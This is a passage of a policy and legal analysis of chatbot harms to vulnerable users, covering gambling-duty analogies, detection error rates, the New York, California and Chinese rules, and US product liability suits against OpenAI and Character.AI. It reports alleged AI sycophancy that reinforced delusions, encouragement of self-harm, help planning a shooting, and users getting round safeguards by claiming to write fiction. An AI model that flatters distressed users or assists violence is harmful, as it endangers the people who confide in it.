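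Lee Gibson's claim against Betfair was the first of its kind to reach the Court of Appeal since the Gambling Act 2005. Gibson, a landlord with a large property portfolio, lost about £1.48 million over ten years. In *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025), the court upheld the finding that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known about his gambling problem. He had hidden it, told the company he was comfortable with his spending and given it evidence that he could afford his losses. The trial judge had also accepted that it would have been very difficult to identify him from data analysis alone at the time, and that the code in force until 2019 was fairly undemanding.

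Gibson also argued that any breach of the licence made his bets void. The appeal judges rejected this because the same reasoning would let bookmakers refuse to pay winners.

The trial judge ruled that Betfair owed Gibson no relevant duty, and that he would have gambled just as much elsewhere. The Court of Appeal expressly declined to decide either point, so Clifford Chance's client briefing, *UK Court of Appeal confirms no change to duties* (2025), overstates the judgment by saying it confirmed there is no general duty of care. Under today's stricter code, a customer who had told the operator about their problem would have a better case than Gibson did, but would still have to prove that they would have stopped gambling if the operator had intervened.

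The regulator does not have to prove that. TSE Malta, which won against Gibson, was one of the four companies in the £2 million Paddy Power Betfair settlement that the Commission announced nine days after the judgment.

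## Could chatbot providers be required to find and help users at risk?

A legislature could require chatbot providers, like British gambling operators, to identify customers at risk, act, and evaluate whether the action worked. Providers already do some of the identifying and acting voluntarily, and New York, California and China now require parts of both. Evaluation is mostly missing from those laws and from what the companies publish.

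### Markers of harm in a conversation

A provider can see when someone types, for how long and what they say. Five markers seem worth watching.

| Marker | Do providers look for it? | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Talk of self-harm | Yes, at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Fiction, research, worry about a friend |
| Fixed false beliefs | OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of psychosis or mania | A novel, a joke, a complaint that is true |
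| Withdrawal from people | OpenAI looks for attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships | A move to a new city, a friend who really is unkind |
| Rising session length | Partly: OpenAI suggests breaks in long sessions | A deadline |
| Hours at night | No sign of it in their published safeguards | Shift work, a new baby |

The last two are the easiest to measure, because they need only a clock. But nobody has shown how well they predict harm from chatbots, as researchers have done for gambling overnight. They would probably work better if compared with the user's own past use. A nurse who has always used a chatbot at 3 a.m. is no cause for concern, but someone whose use has shifted from lunchtime to 3 a.m. within six weeks might be.

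Providers have put most of their effort into acute danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user said in earlier conversations. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In tests where the risk of suicide or self-harm emerged over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39%. OpenAI gives no starting rate, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not growing dependence or delusions that put nobody in danger.

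Anthropic's tests suggest a similar imbalance. The company reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time when it had to continue real conversations that users had with older Claude models about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles. In the equivalent test for sycophancy, it corrected course only 10% of the time. Anthropic selected the two sets of conversations differently, so the gap is only suggestive.

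### What providers do when they detect a risk

The mildest response is to show a helpline. Anthropic displays a banner when its software detects possible suicidal thoughts, and also when a user is writing fiction about suicide or asking how to help someone else. Google's Gemini has a one-touch link to crisis hotlines that stays visible for the rest of the conversation, according to Tech Brew's *Google Gemini beefs up mental health support* (2026). Google added it a month after a bereaved family sued the company.

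OpenAI also changes which model replies when a user seems to be in acute distress. In September 2025, it announced that it would send some of these conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. By October, it was sending many of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead, to give users a helpful reply more quickly (OpenAI, 2025).

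Age prediction is a different kind of detection because it identifies members of a fixed group. Fraser and colleagues describe how OpenAI estimates users' ages by algorithm, makes ChatGPT behave differently for those it estimates are under 18, and lets adults correct a mistake by verifying their age. Anthropic, which bars under-18s, flags users who say they are under 18 and has been developing a classifier for subtler signs that a user is underage.

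The strongest measure for adults requires them to opt in beforehand. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reviews the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message that self-harm came up, without any of the chat.

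Many users may not know that the feature exists. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer who set up a new account saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. The feature did not work in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who are seriously thinking about suicide often believe they are a burden on others. They may be reluctant to name a contact for that reason. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, not wanting to burden others was also the most common reason for using a chatbot, so the feature may miss many of the people it is for. However, members of peer support groups for people with suicidal thoughts had asked for a similar feature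 that they could set up while thinking clearly.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 weekly users and 1,500 of them are at risk. This proportion matches OpenAI's estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, although that estimate came from imperfect detection. Suppose also that the provider's detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the people at risk. Its specificity is the share of all other users that it does not flag.

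| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| At risk and flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| At risk and missed | 150 | 150 |
| Not at risk but flagged | 9,985 | about 1,000 |
| Total flagged | about 11,300 | about 2,350 |
| Share of flagged users at risk | 12% | 57% |

Because so few users are at risk, a detector that correctly clears 99% of those who are not would still be wrong about seven of every eight people it flags. OpenAI acknowledges this problem but does not publish its detector's sensitivity or specificity, and Anthropic's protocol includes neither figure.

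False alarms also build up over time. If each week's errors were independent, then over a year a detector with 99% specificity would wrongly flag 41% of the users who were never at risk. A detector with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag 5%. In practice, the detector would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as crime novelists and nurses.

Human review helps, but it is expensive at this scale. With 900 million weekly users, the less specific detector would flag about 10 million people a week. If each case took ten minutes, the provider would need more than 40,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI needs only a small team partly because it only has to review cases where the user has set up a trusted contact.

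Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real cases. In the example with 1,000,000 users, 71% of the remaining cases would be real, but the two stages together would have missed 285 of the 1,500 people at risk. These rates may be optimistic, given how often OpenAI's clinicians disagreed about what makes a good reply.

### Which response suits which error rate?

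When only 12% of flagged users are at risk, the response has to be harmless for everyone else. Showing a helpline banner is harmless, as is switching to a model that is more careful or less inclined to agree. A novelist flagged by mistake may find the banner irritating but loses little.

If 57% of flags are correct, a provider could reasonably have the chatbot interrupt to ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide, suggest contacting someone they trust, or pass the case to a reviewer. Telling a relative would be wrong more than four times in ten. It could also reveal the user's psychiatric history to their family or alert someone the user fears, so it should require both a reviewer's judgement and the user's prior consent. Calling the emergency services without consent is defensible only when a trained person believes that someone's life is in immediate danger.

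Suspending an account is hard to justify however accurate the detection, because someone correctly identified as being in crisis would still lose the conversation. Fraser and colleagues note that when OpenAI and Replika toned down their chatbots' emotional features, users reported a sense of loss. A mandatory duty would therefore need graduated responses, like those for gambling, but with much more caution about the most restrictive ones.

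### New York and California

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. It defines an AI companion, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The law excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical assistance. Fraser and colleagues find it unclear whether ChatGPT is covered. A provider that advertises its chatbot for work has a good argument that the law doesn't cover it, but the argument is weaker if the chatbot starts asking users, unprompted, how they are feeling.

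*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

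New York's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Fraser and colleagues write that victims can also sue under the law, but this claim appears to be mistaken. In June 2026 the legislature passed a second bill, which would require companion chatbot operators to use age assurance (MultiState, 2026, *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*).

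California's law is more likely to cover general chatbots. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts business and productivity bots only if they are "used only for" those purposes. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are not used only for work, and Fraser and colleagues conclude that the Act appears to apply to ChatGPT. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do and how people use it, so it avoids the main weakness of device law.

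The duties are much narrower than the definition. Since 1 January 2026, an operator must have and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. It must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. It must remind users to take a break every three hours only if it knows they are minors. The Act does not require an operator to notice that an adult is becoming dependent or deluded.

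From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made and describe their protocols. The count will be hard to interpret because a high number could mean that an operator has many users in distress, a good detector or many false alarms. It also won't show whether anyone called the helpline. Oduro wants states to collect data on false positives and false negatives as well, and on how long it takes to transfer a user to human support. Requiring those figures would come closer to an evaluation duty.

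Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. The Act gives no agency the power to fine operators. An operator that shows the required helpline message has met most of its obligations for adult users, even if the message has no effect.

### China's rules on human-like interaction

China's Interim Measures come closest to requiring providers to identify users at risk and act. The Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies issued the final text on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they probably do not apply to providers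 based abroad.

Work assistants and question-answering services are exempt if they do not involve continuing emotional interaction. That condition could bring a general chatbot into scope if its conversations develop into such interaction, but the text does not specify how much is enough, or whether one user's conversations can change the status of the whole service.

The duties match several of the markers:

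- Users must give their age and, where needed, details of a guardian or emergency contact when they register.
- If a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must respond with calming content and encourage them to seek help.
- If a user clearly shows a threat to their life, such as an intention to harm themselves, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly notify the guardian or emergency contact.
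- If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must display prominent reminders that the content comes from AI.

The Measures also prohibit pandering to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Neither American law addresses sycophancy in this way. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, shows that the Measures also require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use for all users, not only those who seem dependent.

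Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how they identify and respond to people in extreme states, so providers have at least a partial duty to evaluate this. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms someone's life or health. An order to stop providing the service is the more serious threat for a large company.

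The Chinese scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin have also criticised the rules (董 and 汪, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*). They argue that the definitions need work and that the criterion for identifying vulnerable groups is too simple and should also include a user's mental state. The Measures give special protection to minors and older people, but a depressed 34-year-old gets only the general duties.

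All three laws are recent, and there seem to be no published penalties under any of them so far.

### Do reminders help?

Lawmakers like notices telling users that they are talking to software, because these are cheap and easy to check. But most people who confide in chatbots already know this, so Oduro argues that repeating it does little to prevent isolation or harm. Fraser and colleagues agree that people can know this and still respond emotionally, but they would keep the notices because they cost little and may help some users.

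Oduro prefers notices that appear during emotionally heavy exchanges and explain the chatbot's limits and the signs of dependence. She also proposes "downshifts", in which the chatbot becomes less intense as time passes or when it detects a crisis. The trial by Kirk and colleagues provides some support for this, because its colder chatbots produced less attachment. Nobody has tested downshifts on people in crisis, though, and a chatbot that suddenly turns cool could feel like a rejection.

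In *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025) go further and propose time limits, daily caps and erasing past chats. They accept that users may find workarounds or move to providers without safeguards. The evidence for erasing past chats is weak, since access to earlier conversations made no difference to health in Kirk's trial.

Another problem with break reminders is that a two-hour or three-hour timer measures only one sitting, so someone who talks to a chatbot for 90 minutes every night will never trigger it. A useful rule would be based on total time over weeks, which is how gambling operators monitor spending.

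### Where the gambling analogy breaks down

Gambling operators can identify customers at risk mainly from the money they deposit and lose, which operators have to record anyway. A loss of £5,000 in a day means much the same thing in every account, whatever the customer's explanation. Chatbot providers would have to interpret what users write, and "I can't do this any more" could be about a marriage, a work task or suicide. A regulator can set a threshold for deposits and check whether an operator's alerts went off, but a threshold for despair would depend on how each provider's software measured it.

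Success is also harder to measure for chatbots than for gambling. A gambling operator can reasonably treat it as an improvement if an at-risk customer gambles less after a phone call. But a lonely person who talks to a chatbot less after a warning may have called a friend, or may be sitting alone with the same thoughts. Providers could test interventions by randomly varying what flagged users see, but they would need a better measure of success than time spent. They could ask users a few weeks later how they are sleeping and whom they have talked to, and have outside researchers link the answers to health records for those who consent. This would be slower and more intrusive than tracking how much someone gambles.

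Licensing is the third difference. British gambling operators must verify their customers' identities and can lose their licences. A general chatbot needs no licence in Britain, the EU or the United States, and people can use some chatbots without an account. A legislature could impose the duty without requiring a licence, but it would then have to provide for penalties and, more importantly, as the QuinnBet case showed, for inspectors with the right to examine a provider's detection system.

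### Privacy, hidden distress and self-exclusion

To find users at risk, a provider has to analyse every user's conversations, including intimate ones. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to health data, which would almost certainly include a score for someone's suicide risk. A provider's records can also be wrong. OpenAI's safety summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in the company's own evaluation, so some presumably contain errors about people's mental state.

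A legislature could limit the damage by requiring providers to delete risk scores after a few weeks and forbidding them to use the scores in advertising or share them with insurers and employers. It could also let users see and contest what the system has inferred about them, much as gamblers can contest an automated decision.

People may also hide their distress if they think disclosing it will lead to a call to their family or the police. Many go to chatbots because they feel unable to tell anyone else. If they describe their distress more vaguely, the detector will miss more of the people it is meant to find, and some may switch to models they run themselves. China's compulsory emergency contact seems more likely to discourage disclosure than OpenAI's voluntary one, but there are no published data on either.

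Gamstop's self-exclusion across companies would be even harder to copy. A chatbot equivalent would have to verify every user's identity, and competing companies would share what is effectively a list of people with mental health problems. It would also be too broad, because someone who wants to stop confiding in chatbots at night may still need one for work. A more sensible version would be a setting within each product that blocks companionship or late-night emotional conversations, with a delay before the user can reverse it. Users could still open a rival's app, but a block they set when calm might keep them from these conversations on some nights.

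### Applying the duty to the worked case

New York's law would do little for the woman with recurrent depression. Her provider sells the assistant for work and study, so that law's exclusion probably applies. California's law would probably cover the assistant, because she does not use it only for productivity and it sustains a relationship across sessions. But that law's main requirement for adult users is to give them a helpline number, which the assistant did several times. The assistant would not have to remind her to take breaks, and she was never misled into thinking it was human.

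China's rules fit her case better, if the exemption for work assistants did not apply. Her provider would have to respond to signs of dependence, and the assistant's habit of agreeing that her friends were tired of her might count as prohibited pandering. Until she clearly showed that her life was in danger, she would mostly see pop-ups with information she already had. After that, the provider would have to notify her emergency contact.

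A full duty to identify, act and evaluate would start earlier. By the end of the second month, the provider would have seen two warning signs, long sessions and a shift to late-night use, and the user had already disclosed a history of depression. That would justify a mild response, such as sending her a message about her pattern of use and switching her to a model that agrees with her less often. When she mentioned that she had stopped answering her friends, the assistant could question her belief about them, suggest replying to one, and invite her to name a trusted contact.

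The evaluation step would make the biggest difference. Each time the chatbot showed the helpline number and the conversation continued, the provider would have to record that the intervention had not worked and try something else, perhaps offering to connect the user with a trained person in the same window. The provider would be in breach if the chatbot showed the same number a fourth time.

None of this guarantees that she would have stayed out of hospital. She might have ignored the messages or moved to another chatbot. A provider trying to avoid a penalty might also have cut her off at midnight, even on nights when she says the conversations helped.

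## Can harmed users in the United States win product liability claims?

In the United States, a user harmed by a chatbot, or their family, can sue the provider for compensation, which a duty to look for users at risk would not provide. They can sue even if no regulator has classified the chatbot, and they can rely on any use the company could have foreseen, including uses it never advertised. A claim against the maker of a companion chatbot survived its first legal challenge in 2025, and dozens of people have sued OpenAI on similar grounds. No jury seems to have decided a case of this kind yet.

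### What a claimant has to prove

State law governs these claims, and the details vary by state. California law matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there and most claimants have sued there. Claimants usually bring four claims together.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect, strict liability | A defect in the design was a substantial factor in an injury during foreseeable use | The model tends to confirm users' delusions, however carefully the company built it |
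| Design defect, negligence | The company owed a duty of care and designed the product less carefully than a reasonable company would | The company cut safety testing short |
| Failure to warn, strict liability | The company gave no adequate warning of a risk that experts knew about or could have known about | Nobody told users that safeguards weaken in long conversations |
| Failure to warn, negligence | A reasonable company would have given a warning | The company's own staff had raised the risk |

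California has two tests for a defective design, and a product that fails either one is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product must be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, a jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, considering how likely and serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for users.

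The second test is unusually favourable to claimants in California. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's Supreme Court held that once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states make the claimant prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

The first test may not apply to every chatbot claim. In a 1994 case about how a car behaved in a crash, the same court limited it to products whose minimum safety people can judge from everyday experience. Most people would probably say that a chatbot should never encourage suicide. It is much less clear whether they have a settled expectation that a chatbot should notice someone's slow decline over six months, so a judge might leave such a claim to the risk-benefit test.

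### How the tests apply to ChatGPT

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, makes all four claims. Its allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI denied liability in its November 2025 answer.

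The family argues that no consumer would expect a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then encourage him to harm himself, and that consumers expect safety features to keep working during normal use.

The family's risk-benefit argument compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's earlier design. According to the complaint, OpenAI's 2022 guidelines made ChatGPT refuse any discussion of suicide. In May 2024 the company told it instead to offer support and not to "change or quit the conversation", and in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content. ChatGPT kept refusing some requests for copyrighted material, which the family cites as proof that refusal was feasible.

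A feasible alternative design is not necessarily safer. The newer instructions also told ChatGPT to encourage people to seek support and to give them crisis resources, and a chatbot that ends the conversation may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. If the only alternative were complete refusal, OpenAI would have a respectable defence. The family would have a stronger case with a design that keeps talking, never helps with self-harm, and brings in a person when the danger is serious, because it is hard to think of a benefit that this design would sacrifice.

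The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no intervention followed. A detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags once but right about someone it flags hundreds of times. If it wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless messages, 10,000 harmless messages would produce about 20 flags. A novelist writing about suicide could also trigger hundreds of flags, but a human reviewer could probably tell the difference quickly.

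Failure to warn is easier to argue when the user is a child. The Raines say a warning about dependence and safeguards that weaken would have let them monitor or stop their son's use. An adult has to show that a warning would have changed their behaviour, which is difficult for someone who has already ignored several messages about getting help.

### Product or service?

Strict liability covers only products, so a claimant who sued over a service would have to prove negligence. This distinction was one of the main issues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a companion service, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides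 only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

A chatbot is arguably a service because users receive a continuing stream of personal replies and nothing they can hold. Courts have also long refused to treat words and ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a published guide to wild mushrooms. The court treated the physical book as a product but not the information in it.

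On the other side, a chatbot provider designs one system, markets it to millions of people and is the only party able to fix it. Courts gave much the same reasons for imposing strict liability on manufacturers. A Florida court had already treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product in a case about a distracted driver.

Judge Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about ideas and expressions within the app.

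Her decision does not bind California's courts, which have not settled the question either. One California judge found Facebook closer to a service than a product, while a federal judge in the state allowed product claims over particular features of social media. In *Argast v. Uber Technologies* (2023), a tentative ruling published on rulings.law, a third judge held that alleging that an app is a product is enough to start a claim. The judge also noted that written trial court decisions have no value as precedent, so only an appeal court can settle the question for California. The EU's new product liability directive avoids the problem by stating that software is a product.

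### Design or speech?

Judge Conway's distinction is easy to apply to age checks, which are separate from anything a chatbot writes, but hard to apply to sycophancy, because a tendency to agree shows only in the chatbot's words. A claimant would argue that this tendency is a flaw the company trained into the model. The company would reply that the claim is about the words themselves, and that the First Amendment protects them.

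Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's output, which it compared to video games and social media, both of which have First Amendment protection. Judge Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained how text from a language model expresses anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether an AI model's decision still reflects a human's choice.

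In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech organisation FIRE called this analysis cursory. Character Technologies had also argued that the First Amendment has defeated similar claims against other media for decades, and this argument has some merit. For example, in 1988 a California appeal court rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. But a chatbot composes its reply for one person, often just after that person has described their distress. That seems a good reason to treat chatbots and records differently, though it does not show that the reply isn't speech.

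Even if chatbot output is speech, the First Amendment may not protect all of it. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a man who had urged people online to end their lives. It struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it, even when the assistance consists of words. If courts drew a similar line for chatbots, a provider could be liable when its chatbot gave practical help with self-harm, but would be much less likely to be liable when the chatbot had only agreed that life was hopeless.

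The issue has also come up in a suit over ChatGPT, a general chatbot. A woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 she argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

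### Does Section 230 protect chatbots?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Social media companies have used it to defeat many lawsuits over what users post. OpenAI raises it as one of its defences in its answer in *Raine*. The *Garcia* order does not discuss it.

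Section 230 would protect a chatbot company only if the chatbot's output counted as someone else's information. The company can argue that its model rearranges text other people wrote, in response to a user's request. But the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider, and a company whose model composed a new sentence looks at least partly responsible for it. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would fall outside the protection. His remark was not a ruling, but it is probably right.

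Courts have been narrowing the immunity even for social media. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's claims that TikTok's features are addictive (Bloomberg Law, *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*, 2026). Chatbot claimants have less need to base their claims on such features, because the company's own product writes the material they complain about.

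### Suicide as an intervening cause

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal chain between a defendant's conduct and the death. They made exceptions, mainly where the defendant had custody of the person, as a hospital does, or had caused the mental illness that led to the suicide.

A California precedent helps chatbot providers considerably. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old man sued a church whose pastors had counselled him before he died by suicide. The state's Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no general duty to prevent suicide or to refer someone to a professional. The court worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering help. The provider of a general chatbot could argue that its product is even less like a therapist than a pastor is.

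Claimants have a fairly good answer because they accuse the company of creating a danger, not of failing to rescue someone. Judge Conway accepted a version of this argument under Florida law. She found that Character Technologies owed a duty of care, even though it had no custody of Sewell, because it had released a product with a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control. The distinction matters most where a chatbot gave poor support without making anything worse, because *Nally* would then apply almost directly.

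A claimant who establishes duty must still prove that the chatbot was a substantial factor in the death, though not necessarily the only one. In its answer in *Raine*, OpenAI points out that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The family would say that those messages meant little alongside everything else ChatGPT wrote. Both sides can quote from the same transcripts, and a jury would have to read far more of them than either side selects.

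Two lawsuits over the same deaths show how much the causal question depends on who was harmed. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old Connecticut man with paranoid delusions, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his delusions and directed them at her. His estate filed a separate case in federal court. Both cases include strict liability and negligence claims, according to the Daily Journal (2026).

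OpenAI asked to pause the federal case because the state case was so similar, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). He doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, because a design that led to violence against someone else might not also have caused the user's suicide (quoted in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). He did not consider whether either estate should win. Adams never agreed to any terms of use, which removes one of OpenAI's defences in her estate's case.

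### Misuse and the terms of use

In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI blames Adam's death at least partly on misuse. In its terms, OpenAI required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards, and told users that they relied on the service at their own risk.

A user who breaks the terms of use does not by that alone lose a product claim, because a company must design for foreseeable misuse. Car makers, for example, have to consider crashes even though drivers are not supposed to crash. Conversations about suicide are foreseeable. OpenAI has a better argument against users who deliberately bypass a safeguard, for instance by claiming to be writing fiction, but a trick that many users know is also foreseeable.

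Misuse can still reduce what a claimant receives. California lets a jury divide responsibility by percentage, even in strict liability cases, so someone who loses $1 million and bears 40% of the fault gets $600,000. Juries may be reluctant to assign fault to a person who was in a psychiatric crisis.

Courts generally don't let a seller use a contract to limit its strict liability for injuries to consumers, so clauses that cap liability give companies limited protection from these claims. Minors can also cancel most contracts. An arbitration clause is a more serious obstacle for adults. OpenAI's American terms have required most disputes to go to a private arbitrator unless the user opted out soon after signing up. Arbitration has no jury and usually no public record.

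### Prior illness

A defendant is responsible for all the harm it causes, even if the injured person was unusually vulnerable. If a careless driver hits someone with brittle bones, the driver pays for all the fractures, including those a healthier person would have avoided. A chatbot provider therefore can't escape liability just because a user was already ill. If the illness would have caused some of the harm anyway, the provider pays only for the additional harm its product caused.

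This rule affects how much the defendant owes but does not help prove a defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a jury imagines an ordinary consumer, who is presumably not manic. Courts faced a similar problem with cosmetics and medicines that injured people with allergies. They generally required a warning if a substantial number of people were susceptible, and were more willing to require one when the possible injury was grave. By that standard, a risk to suicidal users would seem to deserve a warning, because OpenAI estimates that there are more than a million of them a week, even if they are a small share of all users.

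In a 2026 lawsuit, a disabled man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before a suicide attempt, which he survived (Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). Mania can recur without a chatbot, so his lawyers will need evidence that ChatGPT made this episode worse or longer. Conversations from earlier episodes, if he has any, might provide it. In *Raine*, OpenAI says that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT.

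### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

Most of the lawsuits against OpenAI are now in one proceeding. In February 2026, the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped 12 of them, including *Raine* and the case brought for Suzanne Adams's estate, as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. One judge handles shared evidence and legal questions, but each claimant still has to prove what happened in their own case.

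Adults are central to this litigation, although the best-known cases concern teenagers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the claimants' lawyers' summary of the first eight cases, only two of which involved minors. Five cases were over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The other three claimants are living adults, and their claims should show how far product liability reaches when the main injury is psychological.

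The number of cases has grown quickly. There were about two dozen by July 2026, when the claimants' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift (2026), *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December there were 33. The claimants' lawyers expected four suits from October to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A family in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died brought one of the four (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

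No ruling on OpenAI's main legal objections and no trial date had emerged by early December 2026. Coordination caused some of the delay, because the February order paused every case, including any decision on whether the claims were legally sound, until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and the representative of Adams's estate opposed it.

### What the social media verdict implies

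In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who said she had used their platforms compulsively since childhood. In November 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl had allowed the case, the first of thousands of similar claims, to go to trial (Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Must Stand Trial on Addiction Claims* (2025)).

The verdict offers chatbot claimants some encouragement because jurors accepted that software design can cause psychological harm, even though many other things affect a teenager's mental health. The verdict should also make settlement more attractive to companies that had expected juries to reject such claims.

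But the verdict does not establish that a chatbot is a defective product. Judge Kuhl had rejected the strict liability claims in 2023 and let the case continue in negligence, so the jury never applied either of California's tests for a design defect. The claimant was a child when she started using the platforms. Her case also concerned features such as endless scrolling, which a company can change without changing what anyone says. Making a chatbot agree less means changing what it says, so the free speech defence is stronger for chatbots, even though the Section 230 defence is weaker. The verdict also does not bind other courts, and appeals could overturn it.

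After the *Garcia* order, the law professor Eric Goldman warned against reading too much into early successes. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he suggested that such wins might give claimants false hope, or that the lawsuits might eventually destroy the AI industry. The lawsuits seem unlikely to destroy companies of OpenAI's size, but smaller ones are more exposed.

### The worked case

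If the woman with recurrent depression lives in California and sues her provider, she can easily show that her use was foreseeable, because providers publish figures on emotional conversations and her assistant remembered her diagnosis. What she typed about her illness helps her claim, although it had little bearing on whether the assistant was a medical device.

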